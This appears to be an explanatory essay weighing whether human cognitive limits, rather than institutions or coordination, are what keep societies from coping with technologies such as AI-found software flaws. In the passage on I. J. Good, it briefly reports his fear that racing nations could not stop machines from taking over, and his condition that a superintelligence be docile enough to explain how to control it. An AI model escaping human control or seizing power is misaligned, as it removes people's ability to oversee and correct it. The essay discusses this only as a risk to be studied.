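# Whether human cognitive limits are a binding constraint on coping with technological change

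## The question and its terms

Technologies now change within years or even months, while the human brain works much as it did thousands of years ago. Writers on technology and AI disagree about how much this mismatch matters. Some argue that people can no longer manage what they invent, and that someone must build a superintelligence, roughly a mind far better than any human one, to manage it for them. Critics reply that societies fail mostly because their laws and organisations work badly, they cannot get everyone to act together, or they want the wrong things. In their view, more intelligence would do little to solve these problems.

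A case from 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. In April the AI company Anthropic began a programme that gave about fifty organisations a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for security flaws before attackers found them. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and 75 of these had a patch. These figures are early, since maintainers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw, but some had already asked Anthropic to slow its reports.

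By November 2 the backlog was much larger. Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received reports of 5,087 flaws, more than half of them directly from Anthropic with a warning that some might be false alarms. They had fixed 629, about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

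The figures are in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a firm that sells data on software flaws, counts 217 fixes, with only 15 new ones since September against nearly 12,000 new findings. That count comes from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which seems to run behind. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that the ledger showed 202 fixes while the company's dashboard showed 421. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft quietly repair in their own products. The flaws may also be milder than they first looked. Garrity found that, where both ratings existed, the AI had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The headline numbers therefore probably overstate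 the trouble somewhat, but on any of these counts, flaws have been found faster than they have been fixed.

The wider software industry had a similar year. Hendrix and Faler report in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, sees signs that the surge has peaked.

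The maintainers may have been short of brainpower. Deciding whether a reported flaw is real, and designing a fix that breaks nothing else, is mental work, and a machine that did it well might clear the backlog. They may instead have been short of organisation. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a separate security tool for businesses, customers used a less capable, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the faster patching largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait on volunteers and a careful disclosure process. The comparison is loose, because the 2,100 flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious, but it suggests that who is responsible for a repair can matter as much as how capable the tools are.

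The general question has the same form. When people fail to cope with a new technology, are the limits of their minds the main obstacle? If so, is superintelligence the way to ease those limits?

### Three claims

Arguments for superintelligence often run together three claims that can come apart.

The limits claim is that a person can attend to, hold in mind, learn and decide only so much in a given time. Hardly anyone disputes this, but how far human capacity lags behind the pace of technology has to be measured.

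The much stronger binding claim is that these bounds are the main obstacle, so easing them would improve matters more than easing anything else. Suppose everyone who fishes a lake knows that the stock is collapsing and what catch would save it, but each still does better by continuing to fish, whatever the others do. This is a coordination problem, in which all would gain by acting together but each has a reason not to, or fears that the others do. The limits claim is true here, since these people's minds are as bounded as anyone's, but the binding claim is false because the obstacle is the lack of an enforceable agreement.

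The remedy claim is that building superintelligence is the right way to ease the limit. It can be false even when the binding claim is true. A regulator that does not understand a new chemical might hire more chemists, divide the work better, or buy a narrow program that predicts toxicity. Superintelligence might also arrive too late to help, or bring dangers that are harder to manage than the chemical.

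Much of the literature offers evidence that human cognition is limited and draws conclusions about the remedy. Most of the disagreement is about the step between the two, whether those limits are a binding constraint on coping with technological change, and that step gets the least attention.

### Superintelligence and coping

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* treats this wording as canonical. Bostrom leaves open whether the intellect has conscious experience and what it is made of, so a computer, a network of computers or living brain tissue in a dish could all qualify.

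Because the definition mentions social skills, a superintelligence would by definition be better than any diplomat at reading people and finding terms, which is one of the abilities that agreement requires. No definition can settle whether the parties would trust it, or want a deal at all.

Coping with technological change means noticing and understanding what a technology does, agreeing on a response, and carrying out that response before serious harm follows. For software flaws, understanding includes finding a flaw and checking that it is real. Agreement includes setting rules for finders and maintainers, such as how long a finder keeps quiet while a maintainer works on a fix. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut that period from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and to 45 for the rest. Carrying out the response includes writing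 the patch and getting millions of users to install it, and a shorter deadline does not by itself make people do either faster.

People think at every one of these stages, so "cognition" covers more than "understanding". A maintainer designing a patch needs the same scarce attention as a researcher looking for the flaw. Evidence that the bottleneck is in carrying out a response therefore doesn't, by itself, rule out cognitive limits as the cause. That depends on whether the people at that stage lack time to think, or lack money, authority or a reason to act.

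### What makes a constraint bind

The phrase "binding constraint" comes from the mathematics of optimisation. A bakery with oven space for 100 loaves a day and flour for 60 gains nothing from a second oven, because flour is the binding constraint. Economists measure how much a limit matters by its shadow price, the amount by which the result would improve if the limit were loosened by one small unit, which is zero for the bakery's oven space.

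Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, built a method for poor countries on this idea, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama has since carried the phrase into the argument over AI, on the side of institutions (the laws, organisations and settled rules through which a society decides and acts). Hausmann and colleagues start from an economy full of distortions: taxes, failing credit markets, anything that drives a wedge between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the person deciding on it. If $u$ is the welfare of the average citizen and $\tau_j$ the size of distortion $j$, then

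$$\frac{du}{d\tau_j} = -\lambda_j + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial(\mu_i^s - \mu_i^p)}{\partial \tau_j}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the shadow price of distortion $j$, and $\mu_i^s$ and $\mu_i^p$ are the values that society and private individuals place on a little more of activity $i$. The term $-\lambda_j$ is the direct effect, which is the welfare gain from reducing the distortion slightly. The sum adds up the indirect effects on every other distorted activity, which can raise or lower welfare. For instance, cutting a tariff on parts may leave a country worse off if another tariff still protects the industry that uses them, because cheaper parts expand an industry that was already too large.

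No government can list all its distortions or work out all their knock-on effects, so Hausmann and colleagues advise targeting the constraint with the largest direct effect, the largest $\lambda$. They warn that this is often not the largest distortion. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily and still gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax, if its investors have few projects worth borrowing for. Similarly, whether the gap between what people can grasp and what their technology does is a binding constraint depends on how much better they would cope if it narrowed a little. The size of the gap alone is not enough evidence.

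Their main example compares Brazil and El Salvador around the year 2000. Both countries saved little, their workers had among the fewest years of schooling in Latin America, and both grew slowly despite big reforms. When a shortage is a binding constraint, people should be willing to pay a lot for what is scarce. This was the case in Brazil. Real overnight interest rates had passed 30 percent in 1998, the country borrowed abroad until lenders became afraid to lend more, and the wage premium for educated workers was close to the highest in the region. In El Salvador, interest rates were among the lowest in Latin America, and banks had so much idle money that they lent it to firms in neighbouring countries. When emigrants sent home far more money than before, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not change. The return to schooling was below the regional average.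 Although El Salvador was short of savings and schooling, more of either would probably have done little for its growth at that time.

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure with four tests. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, apply those tests to human skill, which is the closest question in economics to the one here. The last test is named for the desert, where camels live and hippos don't because camels can manage with little water. The right-hand column applies the tests to technology.

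| Test | If skill binds in an economy | If understanding binds in coping with technology |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Skilled workers earn a high premium | Organisations pay dearly for expert analysis and act on it when they get it |
| Movement | Investment and growth follow changes in the supply of skill | Responses improve when understanding improves, with laws and powers unchanged |
| Bypass | Firms go to trouble to get round the shortage | Agencies fall back on blanket bans or crude rules that need little understanding |
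| Camels and hippos | Industries that need little skill do better than those that need a lot | Societies handle simple technologies well and intricate ones badly, even where agreement is equally easy |

Finding flaws in open-source software fairly clearly fails the movement test, because the number of flaws found multiplied while the number of fixes rose slowly. The price test gives the same result, since Bank of America spent its money on contractors to patch flaws. The tests show that finding flaws is no longer the binding constraint, but they leave open whether human thinking is, because the contractors also have to think.

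The tests have known weaknesses. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, concedes that the signals depend on the model one has in mind and that nobody can be sure of having picked the right constraint. He defends the method on the grounds that it exposes people's assumptions, since anyone who recommends a remedy must be presuming some constraint and can be asked for the evidence. Hausmann and Tapia report from over a decade of practice that it is often harder to disprove that finance is the constraint than to prove it, and that finance has often had more attention than it deserved. The same mistake seems possible with thinking, which goes into everything people do, so almost any failure can look in hindsight like a failure to think well enough. Santos and Hani suggest a safeguard. Skill binds only when it is scarcer than the other things that production needs, so one cannot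 judge whether it binds by looking at skill alone. Understanding also has no market rate of interest, which makes the price test rougher here than in Brazil.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that new technologies keep raising issues for a society, and that each year it can understand 12 of them, agree on a response to 4, and carry out 6 responses.

If each stage has its own staff who can do nothing else, the stage with the lowest capacity limits how many issues the society can cope with, in this case 4 a year. Doubling its capacity for understanding, from 12 to 24, doesn't raise that total and only adds to the backlog of insights awaiting agreement.

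Perhaps that is too rigid. Suppose instead that people can move between stages, so that time saved on one goes to the others. At the rates above, a team that takes an issue all the way through spends one month understanding it, three months getting agreement and two months carrying out the response. That makes six months per issue. Three such teams finish 6 issues a year, which is the harmonic mean of 12, 4 and 6:

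$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{6}} = 6$$

Now doubling understanding helps a little, saving each team half a month per issue and raising the total to about 6.5. Doubling agreement saves a month and a half per issue and raises the total to 8.

| Change | Weakest stage decides | Stages partly make up for one another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| Understanding doubles | 4 | 6.5 |
| Understanding becomes instant | 4 | 7.2 |
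| Agreement doubles | 6 | 8 |
| Understanding doubles and lifts agreement from 4 to 6 | 6 | 8 |

In this society, even perfect, instantaneous understanding does less good than doubling the rate of agreement. With the harmonic mean, the shadow price of agreement, meaning the value of a small extra unit, is nine times that of understanding. The binding constraint can also change. Under the stricter rule, doubling agreement to 8 makes carrying out the limit, at 6. Something like this happened in the Dominican Republic, which Hausmann and colleagues compare with the other two countries: it grew fast for over a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 exposed the weak institutions that growth had made more costly.

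A defender of superintelligence needs the case in the last row, where doubling understanding also raises agreement from 4 to 6 and the result is as good as doubling agreement directly. That could happen if many quarrels are really about facts, or if a better mind finds terms that nobody had thought of. Rodrik allows for the same thing in economics, where the best policy sometimes works on something other than the binding constraint. A country with enough savings may still gain by saving more if that weakens its currency and helps its exporters. So the dispute depends largely on whether greater intelligence also improves agreement and action. Laboratory experiments with people of differing intelligence address this question.

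The spillover can also be negative. If doubling understanding raises so many new disputes that agreement falls from 4 issues a year to 3, the total under the harmonic mean drops from 6 to about 5.5. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to send fewer reports had roughly this problem.

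## The case that human minds are too limited and superintelligence is needed

The British statistician I. J. Good made the boldest statement of the case, and one of the oldest. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work, which is, if anything, a higher bar than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

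Good's opening paragraph gives no reason for the claim and moves on to how one might build such a machine from artificial neurons. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reconstructs the reason from Good's life and other writings. On Barrat's account, Good thought that people faced so many complicated dangers at once, including the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, that only better thinking could save them. The timing fits this account, since a note by Good, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, dates the first talk behind the paper to October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis.

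Good had also seen machines help in an emergency. In the Second World War he was the main statistician under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. He was also one of seven people who helped design the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. At the peak the staff decoded about four thousand messages a day, which Barrat says they could not have done by hand. Barrat suspects this experience shaped the 1965 paper, though Good traced the paper to his interest in neural networks.

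Bletchley Park is a fair example of cognition as the binding constraint, because the codebreakers had orders and every reason to act but could not calculate fast enough. Colossus, the machine built to help them, did one narrow job, so the example supports building machines for the specific kind of thinking that is scarce. It is much weaker support for building a machine that outperforms people at everything.

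### What Good expected of the machine

Designing machines is intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this rapid growth in machine intelligence, once machines do the improving, an "intelligence explosion". After that, people would never need to invent anything again. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a person, because it was easier to produce human brains by having children. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent for about twice the cost.

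Good expected machines to help with public affairs as well as science. In a 1962 essay that Barrat quotes, he predicted that intelligent machines could make useful political and economic suggestions. He added that they would need to do so to compensate for the problems they caused. He had in mind overpopulation once disease had gone, and unemployment once cheap robots had taken over simple work. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, also discussed "press-button peace", a proposal for international cooperation run through computers. He therefore hoped that machines would help people agree, the area where critics most doubt that a lack of intelligence is the problem.

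Good wrote that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote him often leave out. If people must learn from the machine how to control it, it has to be docile before they have learned. They would have to make it docile using the minds they already have. This is in tension with Good's case for the machine, which is that those minds are not good enough for the dangers they face.

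Good saw the risk from the start. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

By 1998 Good had become much gloomier. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, and he wrote a biographical note for the occasion that nobody read aloud. In it he recalled his opening sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. The evidence for this reversal is that single note, known through Barrat's quotation from a copy that Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton,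 later gave him. The society's profile of Good confirms the award but does not include the remark.

The reason Good gave is a coordination problem. Countries may all see that a race to build a superintelligence is dangerous, yet each may still race because it fears that the others will. If he was right, the obstacle to a safe superintelligence is a lack of agreement, and people would have to reach that agreement before they had a superintelligence to help them.

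### The argument in steps

Put as premises, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. The problems that technology creates grow more numerous and more complex.
2. Human brains do not improve to match.
3. As technologies become more powerful, mistakes in handling them become catastrophic.
4. Only an intellect much greater than the human one could keep up.
5. So people must build such an intellect, and must do so before they make a catastrophic mistake.

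The first two premises combine the limits claim with a trend. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took a similar view of where the trend leads. He expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" without minds greater than human ones.

The third premise makes the argument urgent. People have usually learned to manage a technology through trial and error, which is slow and often cruel but doesn't require them to understand everything in advance. That method fails if they can't recover from the first serious error. Good wrote under the threat of nuclear war, when it was reasonable to fear such an error. People survived the rest of the Cold War without an ultraintelligent machine, but this is only weak evidence against his opening sentence, since they may have been lucky.

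Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which combines the binding claim with the remedy claim. Anyone who accepts it has already ruled out better teamwork, narrow tools, and simplifying the problems as alternatives. The premise also assumes that somebody would act on the greater intellect's conclusions. The nearest thing to a proof of it is a theorem from the 1950s, but the popular version of that theorem is stronger than the theorem itself.

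### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) tried to explain regulation in general terms. He used "regulator" to mean anything that keeps an important quantity within limits despite outside disturbances. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a water bath, and an automatic pilot does it for the angle of an aeroplane in gusty air.

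Ashby described regulation as a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. D moves first and picks a row of a table. R sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and R's goal is to make it *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win here, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. With fewer columns, R would sometimes lose.

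To get a general result, Ashby considered only tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. Under that rule, R can't give the same answer to two different disturbances and get the same result. Each outcome then appears at most once per column, so if R has four columns to choose from, one outcome can deal with at most four rows. Twelve rows therefore need at least three outcomes. In general,

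$$\text{outcomes} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{disturbances}}{\text{responses}}$$

Suppose a storm raises a reservoir above its normal level by a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 11, and the keeper can open a sluice to let out 0, 1, 2 or 3 centimetres. That makes 12 disturbances and 4 responses. By choosing well, the keeper can make the water finish 0, 4 or 8 centimetres above normal after every storm. Even a cleverer keeper could not reduce these three final levels to two. But a sluice with 12 settings, from 0 to 11 centimetres, would let even a fairly dull keeper return the water to normal every time.

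The law also has a form that allows for some disturbances being more common than others. It uses entropy, written $H$, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which of several things has happened. If $E$ is the outcome, then

$$H(E) \;\ge\; H(D) + H(R \mid D) - H(R)$$

The term $H(R \mid D)$ is the uncertainty about the response when the disturbance is known. It is zero if the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. The proof starts from the fact that no column repeats an outcome. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can therefore work out the disturbance, so $H(E \mid R) = H(D \mid R)$. Learning the response cannot make the outcome more uncertain on average, so $H(E) \ge H(E \mid R)$. Since $H(D \mid R) = H(D) + H(R \mid D) - H(R)$, it follows that $H(E) \ge H(D) + H(R \mid D) - H(R)$.

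For 12 equally likely kinds of storm, $H(D)$ is about 3.58 bits (a bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers). Four sluice settings can remove at most 2 bits, which leaves at least 1.58 bits of uncertainty in the outcome, the same as for three equally likely outcomes. If half of all storms bring no water and the other eleven kinds are equally likely, $H(D)$ falls to about 2.73 bits and the minimum uncertainty in the outcome falls to 0.73 bits, so the more predictable storms are easier to regulate.

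### What the law does and does not prove

Under Ashby's law, good intentions and hard work cannot make up for having too few responses. If technology keeps producing new kinds of trouble and the range of possible responses stays the same, then, under Ashby's assumptions, results must eventually become less predictable. This supports the argument for superintelligence.

The law applies to actions, but intelligence matters because choosing the right action requires telling disturbances apart. A keeper who can sort storms into only two kinds will use at most two settings, however many the sluice has. The table shows the fewest possible outcomes for the 12 storms.

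| Kinds of storm the keeper can tell apart | Sluice settings | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 |

Going from two kinds to four halves the number of outcomes, but going from four to twelve changes nothing until someone enlarges the sluice. An adviser of unlimited intelligence is in the position shown in the third row if the government it serves has four legal powers and no prospect of a fifth.

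A defender of superintelligence can reply that a greater intellect would expand the range of available responses by inventing new ones. It might design a vaccine, a safer reactor or a treaty that nobody had thought of. This is plausible for technical problems. Whether it holds for coping in general depends on whether the missing responses have yet to be invented or already exist but go unused, which can't be determined from Ashby's mathematics.

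The law also doesn't specify what the regulator must be made of. Ashby counted an automatic pilot, the ailerons and the rudder together as one regulating mechanism. By the same reasoning, a ministry, a market or a network of laboratories can be a regulator, with more responses than any one of its members has. So the law gives no reason to think that the regulator must be a single mind or a machine.

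Its assumptions are also strong. Ashby excluded tables with repeated outcomes because they make R's task too easy, but repeated outcomes are common in life. In one of his own exercises, a butler waits for an unknown guest, who may be Mr A (sherry or wine), Mrs B (gin or brandy) or Mr C (red wine, brandy or sherry). The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two bottles are enough for three guests. Similarly, a rule that forbids the sale of untested medicines deals with thousands of dangerous compounds without anyone needing to understand each one.

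Passive protection helps too. Ashby contrasted the tortoise, whose shell blunts every blow alike, with a fencer who has to read and parry each thrust. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for this buffering, $K$:

$$V(E) \;\ge\; V(D) - V(R) - K$$

Here $V$ is variety, the number of different possibilities, measured on a logarithmic scale. According to the same page, a controller can have less variety than whatever disturbs it, contrary to the popular version of the law. Its example is a bacterium, which can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

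Counting outcomes is also a crude way to judge regulation. Suppose the reservoir keeper lets out as much of each storm's water as the sluice allows, up to 3 centimetres. The water can then finish at nine different levels instead of three, but most people living below the dam would prefer this strategy because the water is never higher than under the other one and often lower.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, went further and called the law "a limited tautology" that could lead designers to overlook useful kinds of control. That seems a bit harsh, since many useful theorems are tautologies once their assumptions are granted. But the criticism does fit how people misuse the law, by assuming its conditions hold for a whole society without checking.

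Ashby wrote that when a system is too large for an observer to take in, the observer must give up trying to know the whole and look for partial knowledge that is enough for the purpose. An engineer who thought about every atom in a bridge would never finish it, so engineers reason about girders instead. Ashby did not conclude that only a vast mind could handle a vast system. Supporting the fourth premise therefore requires showing not only that modern technology exceeds anyone's full understanding, but also that in some cases no workable simplification exists or people cannot find one in time.

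### Government as the test case

In *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) argues that some problems of government exceed people's "cognitive bandwidth", roughly how much a person can take in and reason about. When this happens, he argues, people fall back on cognitive biases, the quick shortcuts that helped their ancestors run from predators. Dividing the work among specialists helps only up to a point, because they lose a lot in explaining things to one another and leave gaps between their fields. Hiring consultants passes the problem to other people with the same limits. In his view, even a moderately sized city is already too complex for people to manage well.

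The remedy Atreides proposes is artificial general intelligence that can enlarge its own mind to fit a problem. He expects its bandwidth to exceed the human level by several orders of magnitude, which would make it a superintelligence. It would advise governments and leave the decisions to them. Atreides says his laboratory was preparing systems of this kind, so he has a stake in the conclusion.

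Several of his examples are about length. The US tariff schedule ran to 4,334 pages in 2022, and bills in Congress often approach or pass 1,000. He suggests that many people start to simplify after about ten pages of a research paper. The tariff schedule is a poor example because people use it like a dictionary, and a bicycle importer needs only the lines about bicycles. The bills are better evidence, since their parts interact and legislators vote on the whole. A machine that could trace every consequence of a long bill before the vote would be useful, but it might not make the bill shorter, because bills also grow through bargaining, as each group of supporters gets its own clause or exemption.

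Atreides's most striking case is the Colorado River. Under arrangements that began with a compact in 1922, the states of the American South-West have allocated 15 million acre-feet of its water a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres), significantly more than the river carries on average. Atreides treats this as an absurdity caused by too much complexity. He lists over twenty years of drought among the results, but allocating too much water cannot reduce rainfall. Shrinking groundwater and sinking land, which he also lists, are more plausible consequences.

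A lack of intelligence may partly explain the 1922 allocation, since it is hard to judge a river's long-run average from a short record. It is a much weaker explanation for why the allocation has lasted. Comparing 15 million with a smaller number is easy, and the government agency that manages the river's dams publishes the flows, so everyone involved can know that more water has been promised than the river carries. The states still have to settle who takes less, and each has a reason to want the others to go first. In terms of the tests for a binding constraint, understanding has improved without a matching improvement in the response.

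A superintelligence might still help by finding a bargain, such as payments that leave farmers with low-value crops better off for giving up water. Atreides expects AI systems to negotiate well across cultures because they could share what they know without loss. That would clear up misunderstandings, but a state bargaining over water has good reason to hide how little it would accept, and the ability to share information perfectly doesn't help when a negotiator wants to withhold it.

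Tax loopholes are only partly a problem of limited intellect. Finding them in a large tax code takes a lot of thought, and Atreides reasonably expects a greater intellect to find more of them. But he also describes a conflict of interests, in which corporations profit from loopholes and lobbyists bend policy in their favour. Companies could use the same technology, and he warns that if small and medium-sized firms got tax advice as good as the largest corporations have, countries that failed to close their loopholes would face an economic crisis. In Ashby's terms, widely available intelligence would then increase the variety of disturbances as well as the variety of responses, and it isn't obvious which would increase faster.

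His best example may be one he mentions only in passing. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, shortages of wheat, sunflower oil, neon and palladium spread around the world. Supply chains have so many links that few people could have traced them all beforehand, and most buyers would have wanted to know about them. In this case, better understanding would probably have led to better preparation, although companies also need a reason to pay for stocks they may never use.

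Atreides concedes that groups of people who work together in ways that reduce bias can produce what is "effectively superintelligence", and he uses the point to argue that people and machines should work together. But the concession matters a great deal for the fourth premise. If it is true, a much greater single intellect is not the only way to keep up, and his argument becomes one about which way is faster or cheaper.

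### What the heads of AI laboratories say

The people who run the leading AI companies mostly make a weaker claim in public than Good did. They say that advanced AI would bring enormous benefits, and they often add that people will have to work hard to cope with it.

According to a World Economic Forum transcript of a conversation at Davos, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would help cure cancer and might help eradicate tropical diseases, but also carried grave risks. The interviewer asked whether humanity would get through the technology's "adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei answered that people can deal with the risk if they all work together, and that science can teach them to control the technology. His answer relies on human cooperation and learning, which are insufficient according to Good's argument.

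Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, comes closest to making this argument when he discusses science. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), he suggests that most things in nature, such as cells, mountains and planetary orbits, have a stable structure that a neural network might learn. He cites AlphaFold, his company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a sign that computers can model many other complex systems. If he is right, machines could fill gaps in our understanding of biology and perhaps other fields. But AlphaFold is a narrow system, so like Colossus it is evidence for specialised tools at least as much as for superintelligence.

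Hassabis has sounded more hopeful than Good about people's ability to cope. In an interview reported in eWeek's *Google's Hassabis*, he called humans "infinitely adaptable" and said he believed in human ingenuity "if we're given the time". The argument is about whether there will be time. He told TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". Yet in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused on" AI that speeds up its own development, the first stage of Good's intelligence explosion. He also wanted safety work to go faster.

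These statements should be discounted somewhat because both men sell the technology and have a commercial reason to promise cures. Their admissions of difficulty are more telling because they have less to gain from making them. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), Hassabis said that managing the changes to society would take effort even if companies made AI safe. He wanted economists, philosophers and social scientists to spend more time on what kind of world people should want afterwards, and was surprised that so few were discussing it.

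## How far human thinking falls behind the pace of change

The argument for superintelligence assumes that technology requires people to take in more than they can. Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how much people can take in, nearly always by testing one person at a time. There is much less evidence on how whole societies keep up with technological change.

### Ten bits a second

The best-known measurement comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which reviews results from most of a century of research and concludes that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister work out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, and convert that number into bits.

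An expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute hits about 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. Few people reach even this rate. The 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish typing study averaged 51 words a minute, according to The New York Times (2024), which works out to about 4 bits a second.

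Slow fingers might explain the result, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements and one record holder studied his for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement involved. Other activities in their survey gave these rates:

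| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Choosing quickly among options in a laboratory | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
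| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The laboratory figure goes back to 1952, when the psychologist W. E. Hick timed people choosing among different numbers of options. According to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, he found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling added the same delay, which is a fifth of a second at 5 bits a second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a still lower rate, 3 to 4 bits a second, for the mental control that selects what to attend to. Since the estimates range from about 3 to 50 bits a second, "ten" is best read as an order of magnitude.

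Human thought handles only a tiny fraction of the information the senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and they know of no good explanation for why so little of this affects behaviour. Part of the difference is that the senses work in parallel while deliberate thought goes one step at a time, as when chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

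Two other neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, objected that the brain as a whole works much faster. As *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises their argument, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Their objection matters less here, because deciding what to do about a technology is deliberate work. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that he found the original argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

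Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, identifies another gap in the evidence, which is that the rate counts only choices that show up in behaviour. A faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the head, and Jiang regards the size of any such stream as an open question. Zheng and Meister suspect that the feeling of a much richer inner life is an illusion that arises because people could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it seems as though they could have them all.

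The number of bits a person takes in also doesn't determine how quickly they grasp a problem. Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation. A toxicologist who hears which family a new chemical belongs to can guess at once what it might do to the liver, while a layman learns almost nothing from the same word.

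The estimate of 10 bits a second is for one person, and people presumably thought at about the same speed when they were dealing with steam engines. The figure therefore can't by itself explain why they would cope worse now. How well they cope also depends on how fast they have to respond. Zheng and Meister suggest that 10 bits a second was enough for our ancestors because their world changed slowly. They add that people have built roads and junctions for drivers who think at this speed. One way to close the gap is to slow the technology down at the points where a person must react, as speed limits do.

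### What one person can hold in mind and learn

Working memory, which holds information while people think about it, is also limited. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate of seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that the figure is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

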